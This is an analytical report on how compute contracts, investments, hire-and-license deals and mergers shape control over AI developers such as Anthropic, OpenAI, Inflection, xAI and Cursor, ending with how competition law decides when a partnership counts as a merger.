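While Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider, OpenAI could not train or run a model without Microsoft's data centres. A supplier has this power for as long as it would take the customer to replace it. The supplier has less power if it also depends on the customer, since a cloud company that cuts off a large buyer loses the sales.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, buys compute from several of its investors. It had to publish many of the terms when it applied to list its shares in October 2026. Muppidi and Huang report in *Future in motion* that its prospectus called its place at the frontier "substantially dependent on our ability to secure compute".

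### How an investment comes back as revenue

Most deals between a developer and an investing supplier follow the same steps:

1. A cloud or chip company buys shares in the developer, or lends it money through convertible notes, which the lender can later exchange for shares.
2. The developer agrees to buy a minimum amount of compute from the investor over several years.
3. The developer uses the compute and pays for it, partly with the investor's money.
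4. The investor records the payments as revenue. It still owns the shares, and if their value rises it may record that gain as well.

Suppose a cloud company pays $5 billion for shares in a developer, and the developer spends all of it on computing that costs the cloud company $3 billion to provide. The cloud company reports $5 billion of revenue and $2 billion of profit, but it has $3 billion less cash than before. In effect, it has bought the shares with $3 billion of computing. If the shares become worthless, it has lost $3 billion, and the $2 billion profit it reported came from its own money.

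Amazon and Google agreed in 2023 to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic, which then spent much of the money on their cloud services.

### Amazon's deal, traced through

In April 2026 Amazon announced that Anthropic would spend more than $100 billion on its cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS), over ten years and secure up to five gigawatts of capacity. Amazon would invest up to an additional $25 billion in Anthropic.

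Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that, under the terms in the prospectus, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and pay the difference if it falls short. If it used only $60 billion of services, it would still owe Amazon the other $50 billion. It can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract.

Reports differ on how much Amazon has invested in Anthropic. Mint reports that Amazon has invested $13 billion and may invest another $20 billion, while Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* gives $18 billion and up to $15 billion. Both add up to $33 billion, so Amazon had probably paid another $5 billion instalment by the time of the later report. The remaining money comes in instalments of that size as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity.

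Even if Anthropic returned all $33 billion to AWS, this would cover only 30 per cent of the minimum, and customers or other investors would have to supply the other $77 billion. Spread evenly, the minimum is $11 billion a year, less than Anthropic's sales of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

Amazon also sells Claude to its own cloud customers, as Google and Microsoft do. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Reuters calculated that the fee was about 16 cents on each dollar in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). On that basis, when a customer spends $100 on Claude through AWS, Anthropic receives $84 and may spend some of it on Amazon's servers. Any money spent that way also passes through Amazon twice, but it comes from an outside customer buying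 the product.

These sales made up about $7.8 billion, or 48 per cent, of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Its fees to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from the same period a year earlier, an increase equal to about a third of these sales. The cloud companies may therefore be keeping a larger share than in 2025, although some of the fees went to other partners.

### What the circular flow does and does not show

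Circular deals make a supplier's sales growth weaker evidence of demand, because the supplier may have paid for part of that growth. They also expose the supplier to the same risk twice. If customers lose interest in Claude, Amazon could lose cloud sales just as its Anthropic shares fall in value.

Amazon recorded a gain of $16.8 billion on its Anthropic shares in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic's rising valuation produced a loss in its own accounts, because it increased the value of the notes and similar instruments the company owed to investors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* attributes $72.4 billion of the company's $80.7 billion net loss for the half-year to this change, which involved no cash outflow.

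The size of such gains also depends on judgement. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found that Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion. Both parties named each other in only four of the 18 relationships the firm identified, so outsiders cannot trace most of the money between the companies' accounts.

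The sales are nonetheless real. From its founding in 2021 to mid-2026, Anthropic spent only about $9.4 billion more than it brought in, so it still had most of the money it had raised from investors. By then, customers' payments covered most of its bills, and Mowshowitz put its cash flow for the half-year at a positive $3.9 billion.

That could change as larger commitments fall due. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimated that Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, more than twice its annualised second-quarter sales. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that its customers can leave at any time. If growth stalled, Anthropic would have to pay suppliers with cash raised from investors, including those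 suppliers. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has said that misjudging growth by a year could bankrupt it.

The commitments are not certain income for the suppliers either. Sean (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic pays only as the cloud companies deliver the capacity, so delays in building data centres also delay payment.

### Large investors without votes

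The table gives the position of Anthropic's four main supplier-investors before its shares began trading in November 2026. The Microsoft and Nvidia figures are the maximum sums the two companies announced a year earlier.

| Investor | Invested | Further money promised | Minimum compute purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $18 billion | Up to $15 billion | $110.0 billion |
| Google | About $23 billion | $20 billion | $121.3 billion |
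| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion | None announced | $44.9 billion |
| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion | None announced | None announced |

Google's latest investment in Anthropic began in April 2026 with $10 billion in cash, at a $350 billion valuation, and an offer of up to $30 billion more, according to Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026). The additional money depends on revenue targets. Rijo reports that Anthropic withheld these targets from the published contract, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding they are.

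Anthropic announced the Microsoft and Nvidia investments together in November 2025. It committed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity, running on Nvidia chips, and has since raised its minimum commitment. Nvidia therefore benefits from Anthropic's spending on Azure without a direct sales contract with Anthropic.

Anthropic has given no shareholder votes in return for most of this money. Its Class N shares have the same financial rights as the shares it sells to the public, but they carry votes only where the law requires it. Anthropic describes their holders as "primarily strategic business partners". Amazon also has no board seat or observer. According to legal filings reported by The New York Times in March 2025, Google was in the same position and held a 14 per cent stake.

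If Amazon sold its Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, they would generally become voting shares. The buyer would get votes that Amazon never had, although the founders' special share would still outweigh those votes on general matters.

Amazon's stake in Anthropic is capped at 12 per cent and Google's at 14.99 per cent. Each investor can waive its own cap, so the caps protect Anthropic less than they appear to. According to Bloomberg's calculations in the Hindustan Times, Amazon held about 9 per cent and could gain another 11 per cent by converting all of its $6.2 billion of convertible notes. That would take Amazon well above its cap, but the extra shares would carry no votes.

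These investors can still influence Anthropic in other ways. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms and could favour their own models over Claude. Amazon bills its customers for what they buy from Anthropic, so it can see those purchases without having a vote.

But suppliers that have invested in Anthropic would reduce the value of their own shares if they damaged the company by withholding compute. Anthropic's market value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). If Amazon still held 9 per cent, its stake was worth about $180 billion, ten times what it had invested. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought more shares in a $26 billion private sale alongside the listing, as did the chip companies AMD, Broadcom, Micron and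 TSMC.

### Broadcom as landlord and lender

Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPU chips, is a larger supplier to Anthropic by value than any of the cloud companies. Anthropic has signed equipment leases worth $161.2 billion with Broadcom, which has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent in notes instead of cash.

Rijo explains that the notes charge 9 per cent interest a year, or 13 per cent if Anthropic issues them while it is in breach of the agreement. Anthropic does not pay the interest as it falls due. Broadcom adds it to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent with notes and left them for five years, it would owe:

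$1 billion × (1 + 0.09 ÷ 4)²⁰ ≈ $1.56 billion

The debt would be about $1.90 billion at 13 per cent. The notes are convertible, so Broadcom may receive shares instead of repayment.

This arrangement lets Anthropic use chips before its sales can pay for them. It also makes Broadcom a creditor, and creditors have the most influence when a company is in trouble. A lender can then demand new terms before it agrees to wait for its money, while shareholders without votes have little say. The suppliers that finance Anthropic's growth have no part in choosing its directors today, but they could gain much more influence if that growth failed.

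### Why several suppliers are safer than one

Anthropic has committed $276.2 billion to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, about 31 per cent of the $895.4 billion in contractual obligations reported in National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. That total excludes $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements with no fixed amount. Its other suppliers include Broadcom and Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI, which will rent Anthropic up to $120.5 billion of computing on Nvidia chips through 2029.

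No single supplier has the position with Anthropic that Microsoft once had with OpenAI. If Amazon demanded a say over Anthropic's models, Anthropic could move its future spending to Google or Microsoft, both of which would welcome it. Amazon knows this, so the threat to leave can influence Amazon even if Anthropic stays. Amazon also wants large customers for Trainium, the chip it designed as an alternative to Nvidia's.

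This protection is much weaker over weeks than over years. Late in 2025 Anthropic had too little compute to meet demand for its coding tool, so it limited free use and raised some prices. A company with no spare capacity could not absorb the sudden loss of a major supplier, and other suppliers' data centres may already be full. Anthropic does not publish how its capacity divides among its suppliers, so outsiders cannot tell which loss would hurt it most.

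Having several suppliers also does not remove the conflicts of interest, because most of the suppliers compete with Anthropic. Google and SpaceXAI both train frontier models, and Amazon and Microsoft have models of their own, so Anthropic's alternative to renting from one rival is often to rent from another.

AI developers also depend on companies further up the supply chain, and changing cloud provider would not remove that dependence. Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD all design chips but rely on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to make their most advanced ones. Anthropic says TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand. A shortage at TSMC would affect every kind of chip Anthropic uses.

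Anthropic is trying to reduce its dependence on rivals through a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, partners will provide land, power and operations while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. This will give Anthropic more control over its machines but also increase its fixed costs. The five-year leases total $125.2 billion before interest.

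### What it costs to change chips

Moving a trained model from one type of chip to another takes a lot of work. Google's, Amazon's and Nvidia's chips each need their own software, so engineers have to rewrite the routines that do the heaviest arithmetic. They also have to divide the model differently, because chips differ in memory and in how they connect to each other. They must then check that the new version gives equally good answers, since chips round numbers in slightly different ways and small errors can build up.

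In September 2025, Anthropic engineers published an account of three faults that had made Claude's answers worse, two of them on Google's TPU chips. A wrong setting on some servers put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a fault in Google's software for TPUs sometimes made the model choose the wrong words. The engineers took weeks to find the causes, partly because the symptoms differed between types of chip.

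A finished model is easier to move to different chips than a training run in progress. A run uses many thousands of identical chips together for weeks or months, and a team that changed chips halfway through might lose much of that time. Developers can more easily choose a different chip for the next run.

Anthropic keeps its models working on Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips so that it can move work between them faster when it needs to. Its own software distributes work among the chips. This means its engineers continually do part of the work that switching would require. Anthropic still warns that moving its workloads to another provider would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient.

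Switching suppliers may cost Anthropic more in contract obligations than in engineering. If it moved $20 billion of planned AWS work to Google and fell $20 billion short of its minimum commitment to Amazon, it would pay Google for the computing and Amazon for the shortfall. The commitment to Amazon lasts until 2036, although Anthropic could move its software in months.

### OpenAI's other suppliers

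OpenAI went from one main cloud provider to many in little more than a year. By the autumn of 2025 it had announced chip deals for about 26 gigawatts that might cost over $1 trillion, according to TechInformed. The companies' own announcements show that these deals included contracts, a preliminary agreement and a letter of intent.

| Supplier | What the companies announced | Status |
|---|---|---|
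| Stargate partners | $500 billion of US data centres over four years (January 2025) | Intention, carried out through separate contracts |
| Oracle | 4.5 gigawatts of data centre capacity (July 2025) | Signed; the Wall Street Journal reported about $300 billion over five years |
| Nvidia | 10 gigawatts, and up to $100 billion of investment (September 2025) | Letter of intent |
| AMD | 6 gigawatts (October 2025) | Signed |
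| Broadcom | 10 gigawatts of chips designed by OpenAI (October 2025) | Signed term sheet, with a full contract to follow |
| Amazon | $38 billion of cloud services over seven years (November 2025), then $100 billion more over eight (February 2026) | Signed |

Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom account for the 26 gigawatts. When the companies announced the deals, only AMD's six gigawatts were under a full contract, so more than three-quarters of the capacity behind the trillion-dollar headline figure was not yet a firm order.

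Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as OpenAI installed Nvidia's chips, a clear example of a circular deal. In November 2025 Nvidia warned its shareholders that it might never reach a final agreement. In early 2026 it instead invested $30 billion in OpenAI's funding round.

AMD, a chip supplier, gave its customer OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it installs AMD's chips and AMD's share price reaches certain levels. AMD made the offer to become less dependent on the rest of the market, and Nvidia's dominance gave it good reason to do so. The offer suggests that OpenAI had real bargaining power.

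Google also supplies OpenAI, which added it to its list of cloud providers in the summer of 2025. Neither company has published the size of the contract. Like Anthropic, OpenAI now buys computing from a company whose models compete with its own.

Amazon has the most money at stake. In February 2026 it agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, $15 billion at first and $35 billion if OpenAI met certain conditions. GeekWire observed that Amazon was "running the same playbook" with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the figures support this. OpenAI's two cloud contracts with Amazon total $138 billion, or $2.80 for every dollar Amazon may invest in it. Anthropic's minimum cloud commitment comes to $3.30 per dollar.

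The OpenAI Foundation alone appoints OpenAI's directors, so Amazon's investment did not give it control of the board, just as its investment in Anthropic did not. Amazon now has large stakes in two rival laboratories and sells computing to both, so it can profit whichever does better and has little reason to want either to fail.

OpenAI still depends on Microsoft more than its list of new suppliers suggests, because it has also committed to spend $250 billion on Azure. Each new contract makes OpenAI, like Anthropic, less dependent on any one supplier but increases what it must pay even if demand is lower than expected.

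### When the Pentagon turned on Anthropic

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department tested whether a third party could use these suppliers against a developer. After Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in late February that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military, so the announcement, taken literally, would have forced them to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic could have lost much of its compute and nearly half of its sales.

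The formal notice that followed in early March was narrower. Anthropic said the notice covered only the use of Claude in work on defence contracts. Microsoft announced that its lawyers had reached the same view and that it would keep offering Claude to everyone except the Defense Department. Google and Amazon made similar statements within days. The cloud investors therefore kept selling Anthropic's models but accepted the exclusion of defence work.

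Anthropic sued in March. Its finance chief told the court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic's request to suspend the designation. A judge in California ruled for Anthropic, while a court in Washington sided with the government in a narrower case. Hindustan Times reported in October that both sides were appealing.

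Sales figures confirm that the cloud companies did as they had said. Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter was about $4.7 billion, so even if all of it had come through the cloud companies, at least $3.1 billion of their $7.8 billion for the half-year must have come between April and June, after the designation. Amazon and Google also both announced their largest investments in Anthropic in April, while the dispute was in the courts.

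This is good evidence that the suppliers would not abandon Anthropic as soon as the government applied pressure. It is weaker evidence of what they would do if their own interests favoured dropping Anthropic, or what they would have done if the courts had upheld Hegseth's broader ban. They also had a strong commercial reason to take the narrow view. Anthropic has promised Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $276 billion, while the Pentagon's main cloud contract, which the three share with Oracle, has a ceiling of $9 billion.

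## Hiring a rival's team or buying the company

When a cloud company invests in a laboratory or sells it computing power, the researchers still work for the laboratory. Since 2024 several large companies have instead hired a start-up's leading people as a group and paid the start-up for a licence to its technology. After such a hire-and-license deal, the start-up stays in business, at least formally.

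A company that buys a start-up gets its shares, and with them its customers, debts, contracts and lawsuits. In a hire-and-license deal, the start-up's shareholders usually keep their shares, and the start-up can license the same technology to others. Ordinary recruitment costs the new employer a salary and perhaps a bonus, and the old employer gets nothing. In a hire-and-license deal, the start-up gets a large payment, which compensates its investors, discourages it from suing over the departures and lets its former staff keep using methods they developed there.

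### Microsoft and Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in March 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board. The company trained its own models and used them to run Pi, a free chatbot designed for friendly conversation. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023 from investors including Microsoft, at a valuation of $4 billion. But Pi never attracted many users.

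Microsoft announced on 19 March 2024 that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of their colleagues. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later investigated, and the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes the arrangement, with the sums removed:

1. Microsoft offered jobs to almost the whole team. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan became its chief scientist.
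2. Microsoft bought a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the day of the agreement.
3. Inflection and its shareholders accepted a payment to give up any legal claims over the hiring.
4. Microsoft enlarged a line of credit it had already given Inflection and removed restrictions on its use.
5. Some of the engineers who had moved to Microsoft helped Inflection keep its systems running for a transition period.

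Microsoft told the CMA that it did not need a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark, because it already had Copilot. It said it wanted the licence so that its new employees could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. The CMA thought the team was the core of the business, because models go out of date quickly without skilled people to improve them. It treated the deal as a merger but cleared it.

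Bloomberg's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff* put the licence fee at $620 million and the payment for waiving legal claims at about $30 million. According to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, a newsletter summary, Inflection would use this money and its remaining cash to pay investors $1.10 or $1.50 for each dollar invested. Paying $1.10 per dollar on the full $1.3 billion invested would take $1.43 billion, more than twice what Microsoft paid. Unless some investors were left out, much of the payout must have been their own unspent money.

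Inflection kept Pi, its models and the right to sell them. It appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, and tried to dispose of some of its computing power, according to Verdict. In August 2024 it limited free users' messages to save computing power, and let them export their conversations. In 2025 the company was concentrating on business customers, according to Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year*. VentureBeat's *Inflection AI returns to consumer market with Pi Journeys after Microsoft upheaval* describes its later return to consumers with an experimental product, Pi Journeys.

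Formally, Inflection's shareholders still choose its leaders and the company still holds its model weights, which Microsoft is also licensed to use. But nearly everyone who knew how to train the next model moved to Microsoft.

### Five later deals

The companies published few of the terms in the table, so most of the prices and staff numbers come from press reports.

| Deal | Price | Who moved | What the buyer got | The remaining company, and later news |
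|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | About $330 million | Chief executive David Luan, other founders and about two-thirds of staff | Non-exclusive licence to models, data and software for AI agents | Adept carried on with a small staff; Luan left Amazon in early 2026 |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and about 30 of 130 staff | Non-exclusive licence to its language models | Still runs its chatbots but has closed open-ended chat to under-18s; Shazeer left Google for OpenAI in June 2026 |
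| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Chief executive Varun Mohan, co-founder Douglas Chen and about 40 staff | Non-exclusive licence to some of its coding technology | Cognition, another coding start-up, bought the rest three days later |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | $14.3 billion | Chief executive Alexandr Wang and a small group | 49 per cent of the shares, without votes, and more data services | Lost work from Google and OpenAI and cut 14 per cent of its staff within weeks |
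| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $20 billion | Founder Jonathan Ross, president Sunny Madra and most staff | Non-exclusive licence to chips that run trained models | Kept its cloud service under a new chief executive; Nvidia now sells Groq processors |

Scale AI, which prepares training data, is the exception because Meta bought shares in it. Meta acquired almost half of Scale's economic value and hired its chief executive, but the shares carry no votes, so Meta has no power to choose his replacement.

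Reporters disagree on what to call the Groq deal. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* says Nvidia bought the company, while Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* describes an agreement to license technology and hire engineers, which fits the announced terms. But whether Groq remains a separate company may matter less to its customers, since Nvidia now has its designs and most of the people who made them.

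### Why buyers choose this form

Speed is one reason to hire a rival's team instead of buying the company. OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, but the deal stalled, reportedly because OpenAI did not want Microsoft to gain rights to Windsurf's technology under their contract. Google announced its own deal on the day OpenAI's exclusive negotiating period ended. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, could start work at Google without waiting for Google to take over Windsurf's leases, customers and several hundred employment contracts.

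Merger review is another reason to hire a rival's team instead of buying the company. US law requires companies to report large purchases of voting shares or assets to the competition authorities and then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing them. Hiring people, taking a non-exclusive licence and buying non-voting shares normally fall outside this rule. Lessin, Mascarenhas and Holmes reported in The Information that Microsoft did not want others to see its Inflection deal as an acquisition. Authorities can still investigate an unreported deal afterwards.

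A buyer also avoids the start-up's liabilities, though not always completely. Families of teenagers who had used Character.AI's chatbots sued both the company and Google, alleging that the chatbots had contributed to suicides and other harm. In January 2026 both companies agreed to settle several of these cases.

Google paid $2.7 billion for a non-exclusive licence, a very high price given that it already had stronger models. Much of the payment was probably for getting Shazeer back, as he had helped invent the Transformer at Google before leaving to found Character.AI. He stayed for less than two years. Buying the company outright would not have kept him either, but Google would then have owned the technology instead of sharing it.

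### Who loses

When a rival hires a start-up's team, the employees it doesn't hire usually lose the most. Start-ups pay partly in share options, which normally become valuable when the company is sold. Without a sale, the founders can leave for well-paid jobs while their colleagues keep options in a company that has lost its best people. Windsurf's remaining staff were in this position for a weekend, until Cognition bought the company and agreed to give all of them a share of the proceeds.

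Investors' returns from these deals have varied. Inflection's investors got back slightly more than they put in, far less than they had hoped for when the company was valued at $4 billion. Character.AI's investors did well, because Google's payment valued their shares at about two and a half times the price in the previous funding round. Scale distributed most of Meta's money to its shareholders, including employees with vested shares, and cut some 200 jobs about a month later.

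When an AI developer buys a stake in a supplier, rivals that use the supplier can stop trusting it, even if control does not change. Google and OpenAI had used Scale to prepare training data, which can reveal what a laboratory is working on. Both withdrew after Meta took its stake, even though Meta had no vote at Scale.

### What Microsoft and Meta built

Microsoft staffed Microsoft AI largely from Inflection, according to Thurrott's *UK CMA OKs Microsoft’s Hiring of Inflection Team*. Microsoft AI took charge of Copilot for consumers and began to train models. In August 2025 it released MAI-1-preview, its first general language model trained entirely in-house, which ranked thirteenth in a public comparison of chatbots when it appeared. The model used about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with the 100,000 that Tunguz, a venture investor who writes about the industry, gives for Colossus,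 the data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI.

The October 2025 contract with OpenAI freed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own. Suleyman formed a "superintelligence" team the next month, with Simonyan as its chief scientist. In March 2026 Satya Nadella put another executive in charge of the consumer version of Copilot so that Suleyman could concentrate on models, and in April Microsoft offered outside developers its own models for transcription, speech and images.

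These specialised models do not replace the general ones that Microsoft licenses from OpenAI, but Microsoft alone holds the specialised models' weights and can change or withdraw them freely. The more products it can move to its own models before 2032, the less it will need to renew OpenAI's licence. Getting this far took about two years and a good deal of money, even with a ready-made team, which suggests that hiring the people was only part of what Microsoft needed to build its own models.

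Meta's reorganisation went further. Its Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta through shares with extra votes, responded by hiring Wang from Scale. On 30 June he put Meta's AI teams into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with Wang as chief AI officer. Nat Friedman, former chief executive of the software site GitHub, led its product work. Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, became chief scientist in July.

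Meta recruited many of the laboratory's researchers individually from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and paid those companies nothing. The researchers' pay packages reportedly passed $100 million in some cases.

In August Meta divided the organisation into four parts: TBD Lab, a small group training the largest models; FAIR, the older research laboratory; a products group; and an infrastructure group. In October it cut about 600 jobs, all from the parts other than TBD Lab. Yann LeCun, who had founded FAIR and won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, announced in November that he was leaving to start a company.

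Zuckerberg had the final say before and after these changes. Under him, control of Meta's main models passed within a few months from people who had built their careers at the company to newcomers. Google made a similar change over more than three years, and Hassabis kept a title.

Meta also tried an ordinary purchase. In December 2025 it announced that it was buying Manus, a Singapore-based company with Chinese roots that makes AI agents. China's economic planning agency ruled against the deal and told the parties to withdraw from it, according to *China shuts down Manus acquisition*.

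### xAI, X and SpaceX

Musk combined his companies in two all-share deals. In one, in March 2025, xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, took over the social network X at a valuation of $80 billion for xAI and $33 billion, after debt, for X. xAI already trained Grok on X's posts and reached many of Grok's users there, so the merger mainly put both companies' money and data under one owner.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. SlashGear's *4 Tech Brands Owned By SpaceX* (2026) reports that the terms valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's shareholders received about a fifth of the combined company. Musk said the deal would help move AI computing from the ground to satellites. A more immediate reason was that xAI had reportedly burned through $13 billion in 2025 and SpaceX was better able to raise cash.

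This merger changed the answer to the question about money more than the answers to the other four questions about control. SpaceX's shareholders, who have included members of the public since the company's listing in June 2026, now pay for xAI's losses and will share any profits. Musk ran both businesses before the merger and kept most of SpaceX's votes after the listing, so he still chooses the leaders and can stop a training run, while the new shareholders have very little say.

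### SpaceX and Cursor

Cursor, a popular program for writing software with AI, let customers choose among models from several developers. Its maker, Anysphere, had plenty of customers but too little computing power to train strong models of its own. xAI had plenty of computing power but too few customers, and Tunguz reported that the popularity of its Grok models had collapsed earlier in the year. He thought success in AI coding required computing power, models and a way to reach customers.

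In April 2026 SpaceX and Anysphere agreed to work together, and SpaceX obtained an option to buy Anysphere for $60 billion. SpaceX signed a binding agreement on 16 June (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*). Fortune (2026) put SpaceX's market value at $2.64 trillion around that time, so the price was about 2 per cent of SpaceX's value. The deal closed on 14 August, and Anysphere became a wholly owned subsidiary (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*).

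The purchase changed all five answers for Cursor's own technology. SpaceX now appoints Cursor's managers, owns its models, supplies its compute, receives its profits and can halt its work. Cursor expected the purchase to give it "access to the largest fleet of GPUs in the world" (Sunil, 2026, *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI*). SpaceX has since merged the two companies' product and model teams, and it renamed Cursor to Grok Build on 30 November (Exame, 2026, *Cursor vira Grok Build*).

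Buying Cursor could not secure the models it rented from other developers. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (OpenAI, 28 August 2026) announced that OpenAI would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and provide no new models before then. OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI said that Twitter had broken its contract after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

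In 2025, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude after reports that OpenAI would buy the company. Developers have an obvious reason not to supply a rival's product, so a business that depends on other developers' models may lose access to some of them when it finds a buyer. Microsoft does not run this risk with the OpenAI models it already holds.

OpenAI did not fully carry out its threat. It extended Cursor's access when the November deadline arrived, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that Grok Build will get OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including the advanced Astra, with stronger protections on their use. Neither company published the financial terms or explained how the protections work.

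The reasons for the reversal are therefore guesswork. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats several that TechCrunch suggested: OpenAI wanted revenue before its share listing, SpaceX wanted to protect a $60 billion purchase, and SpaceX may hope to rent computing power to OpenAI as it does to Anthropic. OpenAI had withheld new models for about three months, and it ended up with better terms. SpaceX kept a product that would have been less attractive without those models.

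### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and download AI models, for $12.93 billion. It confirmed the purchase on 3 September, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). The deal had not closed by 4 December, when EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that shareholders would receive about $11.9 billion and staff would receive up to $1 billion in shares to encourage them to stay. The US Justice Department has asked how the purchase would affect competition, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

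So none of the five answers has changed yet. If the deal closes, Nvidia will be able to choose Hugging Face's leaders and will receive its profits. Hugging Face does not train frontier models, but it had more than 18 million users and at least 3 million shared models when Nvidia announced the purchase, according to UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*.

Nvidia would not gain exclusive control of those models' weights. Their developers keep the originals, and anyone who has downloaded a copy can go on using it. Hugging Face could remove a model from its site, which would make the model harder to find but would not affect existing copies. It could also make models prepared for Nvidia's chips easier to find or run than versions for AMD's or Google's, which would help Nvidia without changing who owns the models.

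Nvidia says the site will stay independent and will not favour Nvidia hardware. Unless a regulator makes these promises binding, Nvidia could withdraw them, just as Google could withdraw its promises to DeepMind.

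## When competition law treats a partnership as a merger

Competition authorities can block a deal or make the buyer's promises binding only if the deal counts as a merger under their law. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face clearly does. The answer is less certain, and varies by country, when a cloud company takes a minority stake in a laboratory, rents it computing power and licenses its models.

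A competition authority has to establish that it has jurisdiction before it can consider whether a merger would harm competition. Jurisdiction depends on how much power the buyer gains over the other company and how much business the companies do in the authority's territory. British, German and EU authorities examined the main AI partnerships between 2023 and 2025, and nearly all of those cases ended with a finding on jurisdiction, without a decision on whether the partnership harmed competition.

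### How much power makes a merger

Britain's Enterprise Act 2002 recognises three levels of control. A company has material influence over another if it can affect the other's commercial policy, meaning its strategy and market behaviour. It has de facto control if it can determine that policy, and a controlling interest if it holds most of the votes. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) lists votes, board seats, supply contracts and financial dependence as possible sources of material influence.

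The CMA can review a deal that gives one company material influence over another, or that raises its existing influence to a higher level of control. The target must also have UK sales above £100 million (£70 million until January 2025), or the two companies must together supply at least 25 per cent of some product in the UK. The CMA normally has four months to act after a completed deal becomes public.

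EU merger rules cover a partnership only if it gives one company decisive influence over another, meaning lasting power to determine or veto that company's strategic decisions, such as its budget, business plan and choice of senior managers. The companies must normally also have combined worldwide sales above €5 billion, and at least two must each sell more than €250 million in the EU.

Germany has a lower threshold for what counts as a merger. Buying 25 per cent of a company is enough, and so is buying a smaller stake that brings "competitively significant influence". Since 2017 a size-of-transaction test has let the competition authority review purchases of start-ups with few sales. The price must exceed €400 million, and the target must have substantial operations in Germany.

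In the United States, section 7 of the Clayton Act bans any purchase of shares or assets that may substantially lessen competition, even if the buyer does not gain control. It exempts shares bought purely as an investment. A separate rule requires buyers to report large purchases of voting shares in advance, with a threshold of about $134 million in 2026. A stake in a business without shares, such as a limited liability company, needs a report only if it brings a right to at least half of the profits or assets. An unnamed person told Fortune (2023) that Microsoft had not reported its OpenAI investment because it did not amount to control under US law.

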